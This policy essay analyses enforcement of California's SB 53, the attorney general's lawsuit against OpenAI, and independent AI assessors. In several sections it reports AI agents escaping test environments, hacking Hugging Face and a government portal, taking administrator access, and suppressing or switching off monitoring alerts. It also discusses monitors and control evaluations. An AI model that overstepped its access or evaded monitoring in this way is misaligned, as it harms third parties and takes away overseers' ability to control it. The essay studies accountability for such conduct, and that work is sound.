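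Developers have one incentive to volunteer for an audit, since it may reduce their legal liability if an AI system causes harm. But the most careful companies are the most likely to volunteer.

### Federal proposals

OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

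The new Congress may be more favourable after large Democratic gains in November, but Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI bill would be difficult to pass. It could plausibly get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks narrower measures, including mandatory incident reporting to Congress, might attract that much support.

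In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a process for this. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Such federal guidance could become enforceable under SB 53, which lets California's emergency office designate federal reporting rules or guidance at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Developers may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but those that do so and fail to meet it would be violating California law.

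### Whether SB 53 is a good model

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and let agencies set formal safety standards. Under SB 53, a company could in principle disclose a serious risk accurately, follow a weak policy and launch anyway.

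*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, gives a more favourable assessment. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The report also acknowledges that California needs better information about serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models. After finishing their work on the report, one author joined Anthropic and another joined California's emergency office.

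Carnegie's argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it holds only if the law produces evidence and legislators act on it. In the Hugging Face case, SB 53 did not require the report that would have been most useful to legislators, and Newsom's panel proposed a remedy only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation also worries that a federal version would soon go out of date. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise its law fairly easily, while Congress might take years. Even so, California's built-in review is narrow. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

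## Holding developers to their published policies

SB 53 makes a developer's own policy binding, but somebody still has to notice a breach and act on it. Outsiders have four main ways to do this, and each requires them to show something different.

| Way | What the accuser must show | Who can act | The developer's easiest escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | That the developer's conduct seems to differ from its policy | Anyone | Not answering |
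| A law that binds a developer to its own policy | That the developer broke a clause | Under SB 53, only the attorney general | Writing looser clauses |
| Consumer law | That a statement was likely to mislead people | Mainly attorneys general and consumer agencies | Saying only vague things |
| Fixed rules | That the developer broke the rule, whatever it had promised | Depends on the rule | Arguing that the rule doesn't fit AI |

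Public criticism is the quickest way to hold a developer to its published policy. On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) quoted critics who thought the models had probably reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. OpenAI didn't say whether they had, and promised a technical report instead. One critic conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because a Critical model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Two weeks later OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, but outsiders can't tell whether the criticism influenced that statement.

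Fixed rules avoid arguments about what a company's policy means. The law against hacking is one such rule, and it applies even to companies that have never published a safety policy. But the main federal statute generally requires someone to have broken in intentionally, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If the legislature adopts the baseline safety standards that Newsom's panel recommended in November, those would be fixed rules written for AI.

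### GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but couldn't rule it out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when staff make large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before deployment.

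OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the clause, though it called the wording "ambiguous". Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company said the safeguards were required only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for extended periods. OpenAI had written this into the GPT-5.3-Codex system card to clarify the framework. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

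Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of completing tasks without human help, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI published its narrower reading in the system card of the model that benefited from it, and seems to have left the framework's text unchanged. If the critics' reading was the natural one, this was a material modification, because it exempted the model from extra safeguards that the framework had required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but it is an open question whether they would do the same with a safety policy under SB 53. This matters because, if they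 don't, developers can benefit from writing unclear policies.

The dispute resumed in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were later and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged that model, but the company could hardly use the same defence for the newer ones.

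California has announced no finding, and in February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither accuser is neutral. Encode worked on SB 53, and according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), Calvin had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation and Johnston had added his own account. But both based the February allegation on public documents, so their motives matter less than if they had relied on private information.

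### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a broader allegation about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy that counts under California law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the policy calls for OpenAI to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None of the three system cards mentions a tier.

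OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed both GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra Critical for hacking.

The allegation is weak on hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI defines tier 3 for hacking in almost the same words as Critical, and tier 2 for biological weapons in almost the same words as High. A reader of the Astra card can therefore work out the hacking tier. The company also says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some freedom. It defined no separate tiers for harmful manipulation, so there was little to assign.

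The omission of loss of control is harder to justify. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, so there is no equivalent rating to consult. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", but it also says it currently estimates the risk's likelihood and severity. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required a summary of the result at release; otherwise, OpenAI did not do what its policy describes.

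OpenAI could reply that it did summarise the result, because it reports at length on misbehaviour and monitoring in the Astra card. A judge might accept this as a summary in substance. But a model belongs in tier 2 if it can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs reading its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so readers have good reason to want to know whether the company thinks Astra reached tier 2. OpenAI could show this in a table with three models and their tiers.

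The Midas Project cannot take the allegation against OpenAI to court. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI would face at most $3 million in penalties. No official finding on the allegation has appeared. In a statement on a different investigation, the California Attorney General said only that his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

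That other investigation concerned the Hugging Face attack. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, announced it in September 2026 and at the end of the month served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The claims in the complaint are still allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on them, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, mentions no further step in court.

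Bonta makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, a harmful condition that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The fraud allegation depends on what OpenAI told people, while nuisance law applies whatever the company promised.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws behind those two claims but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's account of the claims also does not mention SB 53. It is unclear whether the state will also rely on SB 53, but it could, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB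 53 forbids, but in the complaint's introduction he uses this to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading.

Bonta had practical reasons to choose the older laws. State officials had said that the attack fell short of SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, and neither of his claims requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

#### What OpenAI told the public

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight, even if nobody meant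 to mislead.

The state doesn't have to prove that a customer lost money, only that the statements were likely to deceive reasonable people. Much will therefore depend on OpenAI's exact words, and "constant oversight" is Bonta's paraphrase. American courts tend to treat general boasts, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as sales talk that nobody relies on. A statement that staff monitor every test would be much easier to prove false. The emails about monitoring that the New York Times described could help show what executives knew when the company made such statements.

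Bonta also faults OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. This criticism is less persuasive, since thorough testing requires removing them. He argues more convincingly that OpenAI ran such models in an environment they could escape from and did not watch them closely enough.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the company reported these cases itself, and many may have been minor. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the state disagrees and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The complaint also describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems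 inside OpenAI. A list of the 80 incidents, with dates and consequences, would show whether any others were as severe.

#### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta says he asked for roughly that and didn't get it. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It says the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions.

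OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings without handing over an internal document. If Bonta's description is fair, he received little beyond what the company had already written for outsiders. But he sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. A company could reasonably need longer than that to find and check records of 80 incidents, although OpenAI could have sent the list first and the documents later.

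Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that the public might see much less of it if the two sides settle before a trial.

#### What the state wants

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it gained through unfair competition, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

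The penalty for each violation is small, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted well over 100,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each. At $2,500 per violation, 200 violations proven against each of two defendants would total $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. It is very uncertain how a court would count misleading statements about the safety of research.

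The nuisance claim could lead to the most useful order, because it concerns danger to the public and not just honesty. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. California has won a large nuisance case, against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. That case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. An AI company would replace its models many times during a case that long. Courts in other states have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover it.

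OpenAI may also argue that it has already fixed the problem. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. Bonta says the danger continues. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

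OpenAI's main public reply is that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. There is some support for this. Bonta and other attorneys general had written to Congress about incidents at several developers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes METR's testimony that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave. This could make the lawsuit look selective, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people. If the whole industry knew that models could do this, that may even help Bonta, who says the attack was foreseeable.

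Other states may follow. Fifteen have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, Myrow reports, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's consumer claim is simpler because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the same people its product harmed, whereas in California customers heard the assurances and Hugging Face suffered the attack.

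### A strict firm and a vague one

The main objection to enforcing published policies is that companies will respond by promising less. In a hypothetical example, a developer called Marlow promises that outside experts will attack its safeguards for ten days before every release, while another called Fenwick promises to test its safeguards "as appropriate".

Before Marlow's next launch, two of the experts fall ill and the attacks end after nine days. Marlow releases the model on schedule. Fenwick releases its model after two of its own engineers spend an afternoon trying to break the safeguards. Marlow has broken its policy, which also violates SB 53. If its website says that every model goes through ten days of attacks, it may have misled customers too. Fenwick has not broken either law. Critics will probably notice only Marlow, because anyone with the two dates can prove its breach.

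Marlow's lawyers will then suggest replacing "ten days" with "sufficient time". If the company agrees, the public will lose a promise that led to nine days of testing, without gaining anything from Fenwick.

The attorney general would have little reason to sue over one missing day, and SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. Marlow could also have changed its policy before the launch, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. But lawyers have to plan for an unfriendly attorney general, and they lose nothing by deleting a number from the policy.

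Some evidence suggests that this already happens. OpenAI left its pledge to halt development of a Critical model out of the document it designated under California law, which instead contains exploratory tiers and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. That is a reasonable way to organise the two documents, but it leaves the firmest commitment outside the policy the state can most easily enforce.

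The evidence is mixed. Many policies were vague in 2025, when no American law enforced them, so companies evidently have reasons besides legal enforcement to avoid firm promises. OpenAI's legal framework also covers loss of control, which its Preparedness Framework does not rate. Johnston complains that SB 53 lets a company choose whatever rules it likes and requires only that it follow them. If so, the problem is less that the law enforces policies than that it lets Fenwick's count as one.

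### Giving the vague firm a reason to be specific

As one remedy, a law could require every policy to state how many days of expert attacks a model will face, who will carry them out, and what result would stop a release. The developer would choose its own figures, so the legislature wouldn't have to guess the right ones. Fenwick would then have to write "half a day, by our own staff", which is much harder to defend in public than "as appropriate".

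Europe's code of practice suggests this can work, up to a point. The code lists manipulation among four kinds of systemic risk, and it led OpenAI to address manipulation in its policies again, though without a firm commitment. Developers that must state a number will also tend to choose one they can always meet. Marlow might promise five days and carry out nine, but outsiders would still learn more from that promise than from Fenwick's current policy.

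Credit for self-reporting would help Marlow. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and correct them. The agency can still recover whatever a company gained by breaking the rule. Under a similar policy, Marlow could report the missing day in the week it happened, run the tenth day after launch, and pay nothing unless the early release had earned it money.

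Lenient treatment of companies that confess need not weaken deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, showed that a government can charge these companies about as much as they would pay on average if they kept quiet. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of having to pay it is 10%, a company that confesses should pay slightly under $100,000. It then has a reason to confess, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before.

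OpenAI's experience in California, however, may lead other developers to count losses of control less carefully. The company told Attorney General Bonta about more than 80, and he put the number in a lawsuit and a press statement. Bonta could answer that OpenAI hadn't earned any credit because it gave a total and withheld the details. A written rule would settle such arguments in advance by promising a lower penalty only to a company that reports promptly and in full.

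Outsiders can also compare the two firms on conduct. If each release report said how long testing lasted and who did it, readers would see that Marlow had nine days of attacks by outside testers, while Fenwick had one afternoon of testing by two engineers. Marlow would come out well ahead despite its breach. Large customers and insurers could make the same comparison and refuse to deal with a developer whose policy contains no figures. Published scores have had mixed effects so far, so customers with contracts to offer would probably be the ones to make Fenwick change its policy.

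Some conduct is so dangerous that the developer shouldn't choose the standard. If half a day of testing is too little for a model that can break into hospitals' computers, a fixed minimum is the only one of the four ways that applies to Fenwick before anyone is hurt. Legislators would have to keep that minimum up to date, the difficulty SB 53 was meant to avoid.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the usual starting point for thinking about penalties. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a breach if

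p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the size of the fine, and G is what it gains from the breach. The chance p is the product of several others, since someone has to discover the breach, the attorney general has to sue, and a court has to agree. Vague wording lowers p by making a breach hard to prove, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation, so if p is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, which gives a sense of G for a large developer. If a new model raised revenue by just 1%, and skipping some tests let the company launch it a week early, the extra revenue would be about $8.5 million. The company would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation.

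Running the model for that week costs money. If those costs were half the extra revenue, G would fall to about $4.3 million, still more than four times the fine. With G at $8.5 million and p at 10%, the fine would have to exceed $85 million to outweigh the gain, and a court could impose that only if it found at least 85 violations. The European Union's maximum fine, about $1 billion for a company of this size, would outweigh the gain even with a 1% chance of paying.

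Even if the company has to give up its profits, deterring it still takes a large fine, because a company that escapes detection keeps everything. If a court takes away both G and a fine, the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G. With p at 10%, the fine must be more than nine times the gain, or about $77 million here. Taking the profits without a fine is enough only if the company is certain to lose.

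An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can cost a developer far more than SB 53's fine. If a judge required the developer to install better monitoring before releasing its next model, and this delayed the release by four weeks, the delay would cost about $34 million on the same assumptions. Together with a $1 million fine, this would deter the early launch if the company thought its chance of losing in court was above roughly 24%. That is a high chance for a case that nobody has yet brought successfully, but it makes deterrence possible, which the fine alone did not. Such an order would also make the product safer, which a fine does not do directly.

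Lost trust may be the largest cost and is the hardest to estimate. If a broken promise led customers who provide 1% of revenue to leave for three months, the company would lose about $109 million. Adding that to the fine and the delay would lower the necessary chance to about 6%. But the 1% is a guess, and many customers will stay with the best model whatever its developer has done. Staff may react more strongly than customers, and replacing a senior researcher can take months.

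The company can also lose trust even if no court rules against it. A former employee, or a journalist who has two dates to compare, can expose a breach, so p is higher for a loss of trust than for any fine. Fenwick is less exposed to this risk than Marlow because it has promised so little. Its customers can hold it to account only if they learn how little testing it does.

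## Checks by independent assessors inside the company

A company has to worry about a breach only if somebody can find it, and most of the evidence about a launch is in records the company will not publish. An independent assessor can read those records in confidence. The public then needs to judge only whether the assessor is competent, saw enough and was free to report its findings.

In 2026, developers began to give assessors much more access than the usual few days of testing before a release. Four companies gave METR access for a joint report in the spring, Anthropic opened its internal data to METR for eleven weeks in the autumn, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. But none of these projects was meant to determine whether a deadline had affected a safety review.

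### What a check on launch pressure has to establish

An assessor looking for signs of launch pressure would start by comparing the test plan from before the rush to launch with the test logs, to see what staff had shortened or dropped. A decision record, if the company kept one, should contain the deadline, the reviewers' advice and the executives' responses.

The cause is the hardest part to establish. A test may end early because time ran out or because the result was already clear, and the logs would look the same either way. The assessor has to ask the people who were there, preferably separately, and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time.

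An assessor cannot answer any of these questions by testing the finished model. Someone who tested Larch 4, the invented shopping model, could not have learned that staff had skipped five days of test attacks on its safeguards, or that the original launch date was based on a customer conference.

A clean result is also weak evidence that the review was careful. Suppose a rushed review lets a serious flaw through in 10% of launches and a careful one in 2%, and an assessor who tests the released model always finds the flaw. Someone who thought the two kinds of review equally likely should, after a clean result, lower their estimate that the review was rushed only from 50% to about 48%. A company that rushed six launches in a row would have a slightly better than even chance of releasing six models without such a flaw.

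In a January 2025 post listed among its *Updates*, METR argued that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage risk. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at release. METR was writing about models that act against their developers' wishes, but the argument applies at least as well to launch pressure. An assessor who returns every few months can compare several launches and see whether the same tests keep getting shorter.

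### What the assessors could see and publish

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR then wrote the public report.

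The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week ahead as a courtesy and made minor edits. But METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving its own information for publication. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and did so.

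METR acknowledged other compromises. It contested redactions only when it thought them fairly important, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them. The lack of comparisons is a loss for customers and job applicants, who have to choose between these companies.

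From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR received data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

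That reason is plausible, but the redactions limited what outsiders could check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders would need the evidence Anthropic removed to check her reading. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

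METR read both the public and the private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers had no other way to learn this. An assessor could compare the public and full versions of a decision record in the same way. METR also had the right to disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. It listed in a table the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries METR's text in German.

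Under OpenAI's November agreements, each assessor will examine a different subject. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, ITPro reports. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

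| | METR on four companies, May 2026 | METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Most capable internal models | Test results for unreleased models | Selected models and saved versions, some unreleased |
| Documents and data | Unpublished facts about abilities, internal use and monitoring | Training and computing data, forecasts, the private risk report | Depending on the task, source code, training data and monitoring records |
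| Staff | Staff helped with the process, but METR's summary mentions no interviews | Interviews with researchers | Discussions with researchers, though a critic believes only two assessors may hold them |
| Messages | None mentioned | Results of staff polls on Slack | No access to Slack, according to the same critic |
| Company's power over publication | Could redact its own non-public facts or leave silently | Could redact any non-public fact | For Apollo, may request redaction of confidential information |
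| Assessor's right to mention gaps | Yes, and METR did so when it thought them highly relevant | Yes | For Apollo, yes |

The published assignments do not cover launch deadlines, rejected advice or tests that staff dropped. An assessor might still come across one of these while studying something else, and would then have to work out whether its contract allowed it to tell anyone.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

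Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, a large increase from the three days it had to test Astra. Under the main terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish one report on whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers, and another on tests, internal deployment and whether such behaviour would be detectable. Each report will include its methods, conclusions and limits, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

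OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This may work well enough for questions about training, because the engineer who knows the answer is probably one of the approved employees and has little reason to hide it.

Assessors would have trouble finding out whether a deadline cut a safety review short if managers chose whom they interviewed or if employees had to tell the company before talking to them. Suppose 40 people took part in a review and four of them think it was cut short. An assessor who interviewed eight people chosen at random would have about a 61% chance of meeting at least one of the four, and with fifteen interviews the chance would rise to 86%. If managers chose the eight, the chance could be zero, even if they just picked the people they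 considered most knowledgeable. An employee who has to tell her employer before she talks may also decide not to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable gives Apollo limited protection, because OpenAI may still ask it to remove the confidential evidence behind the finding. The criticism would then appear without most of its supporting evidence. Apollo is allowed to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, so readers can at least learn that the evidence exists.

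Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before it publishes what an employee says, which is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ended a test four days early to keep a launch date. The test logs would prove that the test ended early but not why. OpenAI could then keep the motive out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo could disclose the refusal.

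### Altman's promise of employee-like access

The November agreements gave assessors less than Sam Altman had promised. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with an employee's access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics compared the agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's Slack messages. She asked people to "imagine being an 'employee'" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

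Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He also noticed that OpenAI did not mention that promise when it presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

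Companies also fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competitors at once. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The critics are right about the promise, because an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking management first. Whether the narrower access is good enough depends on the question being investigated. Apollo can probably examine training data without Slack. Someone investigating launch pressure would need it much more, because the clearest evidence of such pressure at OpenAI so far is the email exchange that the New York Times saw. For that investigation, the messages between the people who approved a launch, from the two weeks before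 it, would usually be enough.

OpenAI has already let outsiders read sensitive material without letting it leave the building. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system. They were escorted and used devices that OpenAI issued and kept on its premises. Showing assessors a limited set of messages under those conditions would add little to the risk of a leak.

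### What Anthropic has done about its pledge

By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that these evaluators are supposed to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for their access, reporting or funding.

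Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a standard Accenture does not meet.

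Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator paid by Anthropic might not. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, whose partners had a great deal to lose by upsetting it. A year later Enron collapsed after hiding debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

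Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. McCandlish said that METR's eleven-week assessment had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so it should not count as keeping the pledge. But the assessment shows that Anthropic can give an unpaid outsider a lot of access when it wants to.

### The reviews after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI brought in several outsiders after its models attacked Hugging Face. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers engaged to validate key findings. That is useful, but readers would learn more from a signed statement by CrowdStrike listing the findings it had checked.

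*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of the six-day review by METR and Redwood. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done, and staff answered their questions during a very busy period. The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in a general way, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. They disclosed that, after OpenAI commented on the draft, they changed its structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. Correcting errors improves a report, but a company shouldn't have much say over its emphasis.

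The three researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted in the text. The monitoring review that METR and Redwood carried out the same summer gave readers no such assurance. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more openness in future. Assessors can say whether anything important is missing without revealing secrets, so they should refuse to sign a contract that forbids them from saying it.

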